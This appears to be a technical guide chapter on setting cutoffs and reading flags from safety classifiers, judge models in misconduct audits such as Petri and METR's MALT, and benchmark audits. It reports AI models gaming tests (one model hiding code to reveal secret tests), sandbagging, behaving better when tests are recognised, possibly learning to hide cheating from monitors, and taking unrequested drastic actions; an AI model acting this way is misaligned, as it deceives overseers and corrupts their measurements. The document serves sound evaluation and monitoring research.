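### Related cases and reused cases

The minimum sample sizes are numbers of independent cases. Suppose a team generates 600 harmless transcripts, 20 from each of 30 templates, and its judge flags none of them. By the rule of three, the false-positive rate is probably below 0.5%. But if transcripts from the same template always get the same verdict, the test has only 30 independent cases, and the upper bound is 9.5%.

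A team may have too little data to set a cutoff at all. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* had one test set with harmless cases from only 23 templates, fewer than the 59 needed for a 5% limit or the 29 needed for a 10% limit. False flags that cluster in one template, user or code repository are a sign of this problem. A team can re-test with one randomly chosen case from each group, and it should never split a group between the set that determines the cutoff and the set that checks it.

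Tuning and testing on the same cases also makes a tool look better than it is. A team might try 20 versions of a judge's prompt on the same 299 harmless transcripts and keep one that raises no false flags. A version with an actual false-positive rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing this test. If all 20 versions have that rate and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

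The same thing happens when someone tries many cutoffs and keeps the best. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (2025) shows that, with a simple selection method, the bound on the chance of missing a precision target grows in proportion to the number of candidate cutoffs. A team can allow for this by dividing the acceptable chance of error by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, a 1% limit would require 597 harmless cases instead of 299.

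If the false-positive rate is clearly higher on new cases than on the tuning cases, reusing those tuning cases is a likely cause, though the new cases may also be harder. The simplest remedy is to finalize the prompt, model and cutoff, then test them once on unused cases. If the tool fails and the team changes it, the next test needs new cases too.

### A changed base rate

When real problems become rarer, precision falls even if the false-positive rate stays the same. Suppose bugs in the 1,000 code changes become a tenth as common, perhaps because developers started using a better coding tool. The odds that a flag is true also fall to a tenth. Changes that score 0.7 to 0.8 are now 4% likely to contain a bug instead of 30%, and those that score 0.8 to 0.9 are 9% likely instead of 50%. Only the top group, at 29%, is still above the 19% break-even probability, so the cutoff should rise from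 0.7 to 0.9.

The base rate can even determine which tool is best. In Hu's comparison, OLMo-2-7B missed more than half of the harmful items but raised few false alarms. If 1% of content were harmful, it would have the lowest weighted error total of the six models, even if a miss counted ten times as much as a false alarm. At 10%, Qwen2.5-32B would do better.

A team can tell a changed base rate from a fault in the tool by rerunning the tool on a stored set of harmless cases. If the tool flags as many of them as before but triage finds a smaller share of true flags in everyday use, problems have probably become rarer. The team should then label a new random sample of cases near the cutoff and recalculate the chance that such a case is a real problem. A cutoff based on the false-positive rate doesn't need to change, but the team should check that the flags are still worth reading.

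### A new model version

Updating a model can change every score. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set the cutoffs for a 1% false-positive rate, and then replaced the language model that the probes read. In 18 comparisons, the false-positive rate at least doubled ten times and fell by more than half once. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

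Eight of the ten increases came from nine comparisons, most of which replaced a base model with a version trained to follow instructions. The other nine comparisons covered updates such as a move from one released version to the next, and the rate changed this much in only three of them. Shire and Kim caution that the two groups also differed in other ways, so the type of update may not explain the difference.

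In these comparisons, AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 wherever the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved. The probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, but the scores had shifted relative to the cutoff. A team that checked only AUROC after an update would miss the change in the false-positive rate.

Reviewers can also easily mistake a drop in false alarms for an improvement. In the comparison where the false-positive rate fell, recall also fell, from 74% to 37%, but reviewers would have seen a shorter queue with fewer false flags.

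A team can test for this with little work by keeping the harmless cases it used to set the cutoff and scoring them again with the new version. With 1,000 stored cases and a cutoff set for a 1% false-positive rate, it should expect about ten flags, while a rate of 15% would produce about 150. Shire and Kim found that resetting the cutoff on stored harmless prompts brought the average false-positive rate back to 0.96–1.02 times its target in all nine comparisons where they tried it. Resetting the cutoff this way needs no new labels. If the update has only shifted the scores, it should also restore most of the lost recall. It recovers much less if the probe has become worse at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones, so a team should still run the new version on known problems.

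Scores can also drift between updates as users change their behavior. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a monitor that compares a classifier's recent scores with earlier ones and raises an alarm when the two distributions differ too much. But when Shire and Kim ran a similar comparison on their stored prompts, it raised a false alarm in nearly half of the cases where the false-positive rate had neither doubled nor halved.

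The drift monitor also adjusted the classifier automatically after an alarm, but these adjustments often failed to correct it. After an alarm, it is therefore better to label a new sample than to let software move the cutoff.

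## Flags for misconduct in safety evaluation transcripts

One safety evaluation can produce thousands of transcripts, many of them too long to skim. Evaluators therefore have a judge model score the transcripts and flag those that seem to show deception, sabotage or cheating. How many false flags they can accept depends on whether they plan to read the flagged transcripts, count them to estimate how often the tested model misbehaves, or use them to decide whether to release it. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, automates generating, scoring and flagging the transcripts.

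### How Petri produces a score

Petri uses three models: an auditor that sets up a situation and plays the user, a target that is being tested, and a judge that scores the finished conversation. A researcher starts each audit with a short "seed instruction". In an example from Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the auditor plays someone at the start of a manic episode who wants to empty their savings and drive to Nevada that night. If the target urges caution, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try a milder request. The judge reads both branches, though the target no longer sees the abandoned one.

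The judge scores each kind of behavior from 1 to 10 and cites the messages that support the score. In the Nevada example, a typical judge might give 6 for sycophancy (going along with the user), 4 for "concerning" behavior and 1 for awareness of being tested. The first release had 111 seed instructions and 36 scoring dimensions. The current version of Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists over 170 seeds and 38 dimensions.

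Researchers then sort the transcripts by score and read as many of the most interesting ones as they have time for. Counting how often a behavior occurs, however, requires an explicit cutoff score. When Anthropic measured how often models reported apparent wrongdoing to outsiders, it counted only transcripts that the judge had scored 9 or 10.

A high score can also come from a badly run audit. The judge therefore scores the audit too, including whether the auditor set up a coherent scenario and whether the conversation got stuck in a loop. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* tells users to check these scores first, because the target's scores from a failed audit are noise.

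Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026, the company handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic says the move will help people see the results as neutral. The UK's AI Security Institute uses Petri to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

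### What Anthropic says about the judge's errors

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) warns that its judge can miss subtle misconduct, flag harmless behavior and score borderline cases inconsistently. When the same judge scored the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically had a correlation of 0.75–0.85. Anthropic considers some variation useful for exploration, because it makes a group of important transcripts less likely to all get low scores. The variation also adds noise to any count of flagged transcripts.

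Anthropic also compared five models as judges. OpenAI's o4-mini tended to give scores of either 1 or 10 and rated concerning transcripts too low, so Anthropic advises against using it alone. GPT-5 gave three OpenAI models, including itself, lower misconduct scores than the other judges did, but its scores for other targets were closer to theirs. Anthropic calls this a potential bias. Anthropic had written the judge's instructions for Claude Opus 4.1, which may have put the other judges at a disadvantage.

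Two changes to the judge seemed to reduce its errors. It now has to quote the relevant passages before it writes its assessment, which makes it less likely to invent details. Anthropic also added dimensions such as "disappointing behavior", which gave judges a place to record other behavior worth pointing out. Before this, judges had sometimes marked a transcript as misaligned, contrary to the rubric, apparently because it contained such behavior. Anthropic describes the evidence for this second improvement as anecdotal.

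Even with a perfect judge, the average score would be a poor measure of how often a model misbehaves in everyday use. The average covers every seed, including many that don't try to bring out the behavior in question, so adding seeds can change the average even if the model stays the same. Anthropic therefore recommends comparing models with each other. This requires using the same seeds, judge and rubric for every model.

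### How the realism filter affects what gets flagged

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added a classifier that checks the auditor's messages before the target sees them. In the version that Meridian Labs' *Approvals* describes, the classifier scores each message's realism from 0 to 1, and the auditor has to rewrite any message that scores below 0.6. Placeholder names such as "Acme Corp" and suspiciously round numbers lower the score. The filter is off by default, and users can change the cutoff.

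When the classifier rejects a realistic message, the auditor usually only has to try again, but the rewrite can remove something the test needs. Some scenarios have to give the target unusual authority or conflicting goals, which can look artificial. Anthropic says the classifier sometimes rejects too much or too little. If it fails to return a valid score, the message goes through. The auditor's own model does the scoring unless the user picks another, so it may accept implausible details that it wrote itself.

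Anthropic tested the filter together with more realistic versions of the seeds. On Claude models, the filter alone reduced signs that the target recognized the test by a median of 37.2%, the new seeds alone by 21.7%, and both together by 47.3%. Rates of misaligned behavior stayed broadly similar for most models, but several models took fewer unrequested drastic actions. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic concluded that the planted opportunities had probably become too easy to miss, because they came later and among more mundane material.

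The number of flags can therefore fall without any improvement in the model. Suppose the target notices the planted opportunity in 80 of 100 audits and misuses it in a tenth of those, which gives eight cases of misconduct. If the audits become more realistic and it notices only 50, the same rate of misuse gives five. Teams should record how often the target noticed the opportunity and shouldn't compare filtered runs with unfiltered ones.

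Petri 3.0, released in May 2026, has an add-on that avoids some of the artificiality. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, the add-on tests a model inside real coding software, such as Claude Code, with the system prompt and tools the model would have in normal use. The improvement is hard to measure because researchers often have another judge model decide whether a test transcript looks more realistic than a real one. *Measuring eval awareness*, a LessWrong post, calls this measure fragile.

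### Three uses of the same flags

Suppose a team runs 1,000 audits on each of two models. Model A misbehaves in 10 and model B in 20. The judge has 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. The last row shows the results if the false-positive rate is only 3% for model B but still 5% for model A.

| | Real misconduct | True flags | False flags | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 9 | 50 | 5.9% |
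| Model B | 20 | 18 | 49 | 6.7% |
| Model B, lenient judge | 20 | 18 | 29 | 4.7% |

This judge works well for choosing which transcripts to read. In the first two rows, reviewers read 126 transcripts instead of 2,000 and find 27 of the 30 real cases. About 21% of the flags are true, well above the 6.6% break-even probability in the earlier transcript-review example. Reading the flagged transcripts takes 63 hours at 30 minutes each, compared with 1,000 hours for all of them.

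The same flags give a very poor estimate of how often each model misbehaves. Model B misbehaves twice as often as model A, but its flag rate is only slightly higher. If the judge is lenient toward model B, model B even appears to misbehave less often than model A. Correcting the observed rates could fix this, but only if the team measures the judge's errors separately for each model, because one shared false-positive rate wouldn't reveal the leniency.

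A release decision needs stronger evidence than a single unchecked flag. In the earlier example, delaying a release was worthwhile only if the problem was at least 60% likely to be real, so someone has to confirm the misconduct first. One serious confirmed case may justify a delay even if the overall rate of misconduct is unknown.

Developers may also treat a lack of flags as evidence that a model is safe, and missed problems then matter more than false alarms. METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models, warns in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. If such training halved the judge's recall on model B, confirmed cases would fall from 18 to 9 even though the model misbehaved just as often.

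### Measured errors of judge models

Judges can react to wording that has nothing to do with safety. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, gave 11 judge models pairs of almost identical answers and asked which was safer. One answer in each pair had an extra feature, such as an opening apology, but the harmful content was the same, so the correct verdict was a tie. Most judges favored the apologetic version, and GPT-4 Turbo did so in nearly 100% of its verdicts.

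The effect was smaller in a more realistic test with answers from two different models. Adding apologies to all of one model's answers changed its win rate by up to 15 percentage points, depending on the judge. A model that won half the comparisons could therefore win about 65% without becoming any safer. The order of the answers had a larger effect, up to 29 points. Averaging the verdicts of several carefully chosen judges reduced these effects but didn't eliminate them.

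Agreement with human labels may not reveal that a judge is swayed by apologies. If most safe answers in a test set begin with an apology, a judge that responds only to apologies will agree with people most of the time. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that judges that agreed more with people weren't necessarily more robust. The models they tested are now old, and the answers were much shorter than an agent transcript. A team can check its own judge by adding an apology to transcripts it has already labeled and having the judge score them again.

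Judges can also fail in opposite directions, as in the comparison of content moderators described earlier. If 10% of a batch were harmful, then at the error rates Hu measured, Llama-3.1-8B would flag about 86% of the batch and OLMo-2-7B about 13%. OLMo's figure is close to the true rate only because its false flags roughly offset the harmful items it misses. About two-thirds of its flags would be false, so reviewers couldn't trust the flags even though the estimated rate is close.

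The models were overconfident, but their confidence still helped identify which verdicts people should review. When the least confident half of the verdicts went to human reviewers, the average error rate on the rest fell from 26% to 15%. The test used individual moderation items, so the benefit may differ for long transcripts.

*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) had three newer judges score the same Petri transcripts. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (read on the same scale as Cohen's kappa), was 0.63 for harmful compliance, 0.69 for reward hacking and 0.75 for sycophancy. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 ranked the transcripts very similarly, but the third judge, MiniMax M2.5, often ranked them differently.

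Judge models sometimes decline to score a transcript. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), Claude Opus 5 declined to rate the auditor's behavior in 126 of 893 transcripts, mostly about cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. GPT-5.6 Sol declined only nine. A team that counted a missing score as "no problem found" would miss misconduct in the areas where it could do the most harm.

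Human checks can make a detector look better than it is. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) reports 100% agreement between a human reviewer and one detector, but the reviewer could see the automatic labels and confirmed all the labels for each transcript in one step. Another detector looked for signs that an agent had verified its work. People found no such signs in 75 of 81 cases, so high raw agreement was easy to achieve, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.29.

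### Published precision and recall

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes results for a monitor that checks a model's reasoning for deception. According to AEI, a US think tank, the monitor had 81% precision and 84% recall. OpenAI found deceptive reasoning in about 4.8% of responses from its o3 model and 2.1% of those from GPT-5-thinking.

These figures can't be applied to both models without knowing which transcripts the precision was measured on. If 4.8% and 2.1% are the shares the monitor flagged for o3 and GPT-5-thinking, and 81% of its flags on o3 were true, its false-positive rate on o3 would be just under 1%. If that rate and the recall were the same for GPT-5-thinking, only about 55% of the flags on that model would be true, because deception was rarer. The real rate of deception would have fallen from about 4.6% to 1.4%, a larger drop than the flagged shares suggest.

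METR's *MALT* (2025) is a set of 10,919 labeled agent transcripts for testing monitors that flag misconduct. It includes examples of reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) and sandbagging (performing badly on purpose). The best monitors caught 80–90% of these cases at a false-positive rate of 5%. METR considers this useful where people have time to review some false positives, but not yet good enough where only very few are acceptable.

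At a 5% false-positive rate, the share of flags that are true can differ greatly between tasks. METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, one of its task sets, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. If a monitor with that false-positive rate had 85% recall, about 11% of its flags would be true on HCAST and about 88% on RE-Bench. Reviewers should check almost any HCAST flag, while the number of RE-Bench flags might be a usable count of cheating runs without much correction.

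Errors in the labels limit how precisely anyone can measure a monitor's accuracy. METR expects about 6% of the transcripts that it presumed harmless but didn't review to be mislabeled. If those errors were all unnoticed misconduct, a perfect monitor tested on that set would appear to have a false-positive rate of about 6%. METR therefore reports results only for transcripts that people reviewed. Most of its sandbagging examples came from models told to underperform, and METR warns that they are often more obvious than real cases.

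### How cheating changed the result for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The test uses more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR normally counts cheating as a failure.

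METR (2026) defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in early submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software for running agents. The model's measured result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs with cheating.

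| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because dropping the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

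METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't explain how METR found the cheating or how often its labels are wrong. In 2025, METR described two methods it used for o3. On RE-Bench, people examined runs with unusually high scores. That method doesn't work on HCAST, where scores can't exceed 1, so METR used a language model to look for suspicious transcripts. Both methods had a "very high false-positive rate", so METR used them only to choose runs for people to review. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says METR had since improved its monitors.

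Human review can remove false flags but can't recover cheating that both methods missed. METR compared the methods on one set of runs by an older Claude model. The language model found four cases and the search for high scores found three, including two that both found, for a total of five. If the methods missed cases independently, the expected total would be about six (4 × 3 / 2), which suggests that both missed one. This is a rough guess because there were so few cases, and it would be too low if some cheating was hard for both methods to detect.

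A simplified example shows how a false flag would affect each treatment. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 12-hour tasks. It succeeds honestly in four and fails in two, and METR flags the other four successes as cheating. If all four flags are correct, the success rate is 40% when cheating counts as failure, 67% when METR drops the flagged runs (four of six), and 80% when cheating counts as success. The time horizon is therefore below 12 hours under the first treatment and above 12 hours under the other two.

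If one of the four flags is false, the correct success rates are 50%, 71% and 80%. The false flag therefore lowers the first rate most and doesn't affect the last. The next table shows how each type of error changes the estimated time horizon.

| Error | Cheating counts as failure | Run dropped | Cheating counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging an honest success | Too low | Too low | No change |
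| Flagging an honest failure | No change | Too high | Too high, if the run then counts as a success |
| Missing a successful cheat | Too high | Too high | No change |

The last column is the least sensitive to false flags on successful runs, but it credits the model for work the model didn't do. For METR's usual method, rechecking flagged successes helps most on tasks near the estimated time horizon, where a few labels can change the estimate. *How to game the METR plot* points out that an earlier set of METR tasks had only 14 samples between one and four hours long. The newer set may have more, but METR still lacked data on long tasks when it dropped the cheating runs.

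Perfect flags wouldn't be enough to determine which figure is right either, because a run in which the model cheats doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly. The estimate of 11.3 hours is fair if GPT-5.6 Sol cheated only when it was stuck, but too low if it also cheated on tasks it could have solved. Rerunning the same tasks after fixing the loopholes would be more informative than rechecking the labels.

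METR based its judgment about risk on other evidence. The results OpenAI had shared from other benchmarks, along with the long-term trend, suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models. METR concluded that the model wouldn't enable fully automated AI research. It also found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was visible, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice more dangerous behavior too. METR might become more concerned if a future model showed much less misconduct, since the model could have learned to hide it.

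### When reviewers disagree about what counts

Reviewers who agree on what a model did can still disagree about whether it was misconduct. In one METR task, models often wrote code to read the answers to a programming contest, wrongly assuming that they were available. METR counted this as reward hacking because the models may have learned the habit by cheating in training, but acknowledged that the label was debatable.

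In another task, the instructions allowed only a few programming operations, and models often used forbidden ones. METR left this task out of its count because it couldn't tell whether the models were cheating or had simply forgotten the rule. Reading the transcripts more carefully might not settle this case or the earlier one, since the earlier one depends on whether a failed attempt to cheat counts as cheating, and this one on whether cheating has to be deliberate.

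Developers' definitions can be just as open to dispute. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.4 Thinking for deceptive behavior include "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations", which some reviewers might consider merely annoying. Anthropic acknowledges that reasonable people will disagree about what "misaligned behavior" means. Some models in its tests tried to report a company for dumping clean water into the ocean, even though the documents said the water was harmless. A reviewer could see that as dangerous overreach or as a simple mistake.

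The choice of reviewer can change an estimated rate as much as the choice of judge. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) studied what AI companions say about themselves and asked two people whether each new statement added anything to earlier ones. Given identical instructions, they agreed on only 58 of 100 pairs. The estimate based on this question was about a quarter using the judge's labels, roughly a third using the labels both people agreed on, and between half and three-fifths using either person's labels alone.

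Evaluators sometimes resolve such disagreements in the judge's favor. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) had a person check three judges on ten transcripts each, without seeing the judges' verdicts. One judge agreed with the person on 7 of 10, and the paper attributes the disagreement to the person misreading the rubric. Even if that is right, a rubric that a careful reader can misread probably needs rewriting. With only ten transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for that judge's agreement rate runs from about 35% to 93%.

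A team can separate the two kinds of disagreement by asking reviewers about the facts before asking for a verdict. For example, it can ask whether the model opened the hidden tests, whether the instructions forbade it, and whether the model's score depended on what it found. If reviewers disagree on these facts, they need to look at the transcript again. If they agree on the facts but not the verdict, the team has to decide what it wants to measure.

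Suppose that 30 of 1,000 runs are clear cases of cheating and reviewers disagree about another 20. Someone looking for examples should read all 50. Someone estimating the cheating rate should report both 3% and 5% and explain the difference. A team making a release decision should choose its definition of cheating before it sees the results, so that it can't pick the one that gives the answer it wants. If reviewers label different kinds of cheating separately, as METR does in MALT, other people can apply their own definitions without rereading every transcript.

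## Flags for faulty questions in benchmarks

A faulty benchmark question can lower a model's score if the answer key is wrong, the wording is ambiguous, or the grading software rejects a correct answer because of its format. It can also raise the score, as when the tests for a coding task accept an unfinished solution. Benchmark maintainers find suspicious questions by looking at those that strong models keep failing, searching many models' answers for odd patterns, or having a person or an AI model reread the questions. They can then correct a faulty question, remove it, or retire the whole benchmark.

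Correcting a question also means correcting old scores. In January 2026, the research organization Epoch AI found faults in two problems from the hardest tier of FrontierMath, its benchmark of advanced mathematics. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, one fault was in the grader, so Epoch could regrade the answers models had already given. The other was in the problem statement, so Epoch reran every model that had scored over 10% on the tier. Only two of them solved the corrected problem. The private set has 48 problems, so each is worth about two percentage points.

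### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of a problem and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check whether its solution is correct. OpenAI published the set in 2024, after three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark to filter out the flawed ones.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many flawed tasks remained in the benchmark. The company audited 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 26 they checked for features that the description didn't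 mention. The other seven had various faults. One task's tests look for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.

The audit found 82 faulty tasks among the 138 it covered (59.4%), or 16% of all 500. The 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose those 138 tasks for how often o3 failed them. o3 consistently passed the other 362, so tests that reject correct solutions should be much rarer there. The total may still be higher than 82, since the unaudited tasks may also have faults. Some of their tests may be too lenient, and a search through a model's failures is unlikely to find those, because the model passes them.

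If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so models would have had little room left to show progress. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. All the frontier models that OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions, which suggests that they had seen them in training. Removing the 82 tasks wouldn't have solved this problem. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-bench Pro.

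OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified and also competes on it. Admitting the faults reflected badly on its earlier review but also gave it an explanation for its models' failures. OpenAI doesn't report that anyone outside the company rechecked its verdicts on the 138 tasks. However, a critic of its new recommendation agreed that SWE-bench Verified rejects correct solutions, and noted that others had already documented this.

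### SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, has 731 public tasks in four programming languages. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, also adopted it for its public dashboard, as CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the company's recommendation and estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. The estimate came from the following steps:

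1. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks.
2. AI agents inspected the code for each flagged task and ran its tests, repeating the investigation several times. A researcher read their summaries and judged 200 tasks to be broken, or 27.4% of the 731.
3. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task. This review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

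The filter's precision was therefore 70% by the researcher's verdicts and 87% by the engineers'. Its recall is unknown, because neither review covered the 445 tasks it didn't flag. If 10% of those were broken, the share of all tasks that are broken, by the engineers' verdicts, would rise from 34% to about 40%. The engineers formed their own opinion before reading the filter's analysis, but they reviewed only flagged tasks, so they may have expected to find faults. Including some unflagged tasks would have tested the filter's recall and whether that expectation influenced the engineers' verdicts.

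The best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks, or 587, which is hard to reconcile with 249 broken ones. Lenient tests explain part of this, since the engineers chose them as the main fault in about 69 of the broken tasks. The other 180 should be hard to pass even with a correct solution. Even if the model passed all 551 tasks outside that group, it must have passed at least 36 of the 180. It may have guessed what the tests required or already known the original solution, or the engineers may have been wrong about some of these tasks.

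Copying is another possibility. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had dropped SWE-bench Pro in June because some models copied the solution from a project's history. This also helped OpenAI, whose Codex agent with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 points on SWE-bench Pro and 64 to 84 on the other tests in the ranking. Replacing SWE-bench Pro with a different benchmark raised Codex's overall score from 65 to 76, ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8 at 73. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to find fault with SWE-bench Pro, although Artificial Analysis had dropped it first.

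The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an outside check months before OpenAI's audit, on the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark. Its author examined 100 random tasks, with help from Claude, and found that lenient tests were the most common fault. In one task, users should be able to register without an email address, but both tests supply one. Another task's tests wrongly expect the condition "is not one of" to be false for a number that isn't on the list.

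The post doesn't estimate the overall share of faulty tasks. A commenter who had audited the whole set put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. That is lower than OpenAI's 30%, which also counts lenient tests, a fault that doesn't make a task unsolvable. Without the tasks whose main fault was lenient tests, the engineers' figure would be about 25%, close to the top of the commenter's range.

### FrontierMath

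On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review of its benchmark had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were correct but waited for a full human review before releasing new scores.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes the new version released on June 12, which corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total. The first flags covered a third of the problems, so the final count includes faulty problems found after the May notice. Epoch doesn't report how many of the original flags its human reviewers rejected, so the precision of the AI review is unknown.

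According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the errors were "small but critical", and scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed similar. The effect on scores could be large. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the first three tiers of the old version, where 128 of 300 problems were faulty. If no model could get credit for a faulty problem, the maximum score was about 57%, and GPT-5.4 Pro had solved about 87% of the sound problems. The 87% figure is an upper limit, because the model may have earned credit on some faulty problems.

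OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owns 300 of the questions and can see them and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50. On the first three tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems outside the holdout and 42% of those in it. On the hardest tier, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. Neither difference is statistically significant. When the new version came out, the leading model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so the revision didn't put an OpenAI model in first place.

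Only 12 of the 338 remaining problems are public. Keeping the others private makes it harder for models to learn the answers in training, but it also prevents most outsiders from checking Epoch's corrections.

### Finding faults from patterns in the answers

An auditor can also look for faulty questions without reading any of them. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, start from the common practice of summarizing a model by its average score. If one number is enough, then a single underlying ability should determine a model's chance of answering each question:

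P(model i answers question j correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability of i − difficulty of j))

In the Rasch model, which comes from research on human exams, higher ability raises the chance of success on every question. AI models that do well on one question should therefore tend to do well on the others. If weak models pass a question and strong ones fail it, the question may be faulty.

One question in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, asks for a stereotyped character who is a "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur", using "bird" as slang for a woman. Models that wrote about actual birds scored higher than models that understood the slang.

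For their main test, the researchers calculated each question's average correlation with all the others. They used tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that a right or wrong answer shows whether a continuous skill is above or below a threshold. Reviewers then checked the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. Precision was highest on one benchmark, at 84%, where 42 of the 50 flagged questions had real faults.

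The method can miss many faults. Earlier reviewers found 88 faulty questions among 997 in GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, so checking 50 could find at most 57% of them. In AIR-Bench, 50 questions are less than 1% of the benchmark. Flags also become less accurate if the answers come from only a few similar models. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations, which a new or private benchmark may not have.

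Valid questions that test an unusual skill can trigger false flags. A question about Thai grammar might look suspicious in a mathematics benchmark, because the models that are best at mathematics aren't necessarily the best at Thai. The researchers show that the expected correlations can become negative when questions require different abilities. Removing every such question would make the benchmark measure a narrower skill.

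A language model can do part of the review. Truong and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 the first 100 GSM8K questions, along with the answer key and some models' responses, and report that it identified faulty questions with 98% precision. Human reviewers considered about 30 of the 100 faulty. With so few faulty questions, one false flag would lower precision to about 97%, so the 98% may be the share of all verdicts that were right.

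Almost all of these 30 faults were in the grading. For one question, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Repairing the grader fixes such faults without discarding the question. Unlike the faults in FrontierMath, these can also change the ranking of models. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second after corrections.

The Stanford research team wasn't selling a model of its own, though its funders included OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. The GSM8K test used labels from an earlier, separate study, but one of AIR-Bench's authors checked the flags on AIR-Bench. The team has published its code and its list of faulty questions, so others can review the verdicts.

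### Removing too many questions or too few

A faulty question left in a benchmark can limit scores and hide progress. If a false flag removes a valid question that models fail, their scores rise even though the models haven't improved. The SWE-bench Verified audit shows how large both effects can be. A model that passes only the 362 tasks OpenAI didn't audit would score 72.4% on the full set of 500 tasks, but 100% if the 138 audited tasks were removed.

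| Tasks removed | Tasks left | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 72.4% |
| Half of the 82 faulty tasks | 459 | 78.9% |
| All 82 faulty tasks | 418 | 86.6% |
| All 138 audited tasks | 362 | 100% |

Removing all 138 tasks without checking them would have discarded 56 in which the reviewers found no serious fault, and the model would have appeared perfect. Removing 56 valid tasks at random would have left the expected score at 86.6%, so the bias comes from choosing tasks that the model failed.

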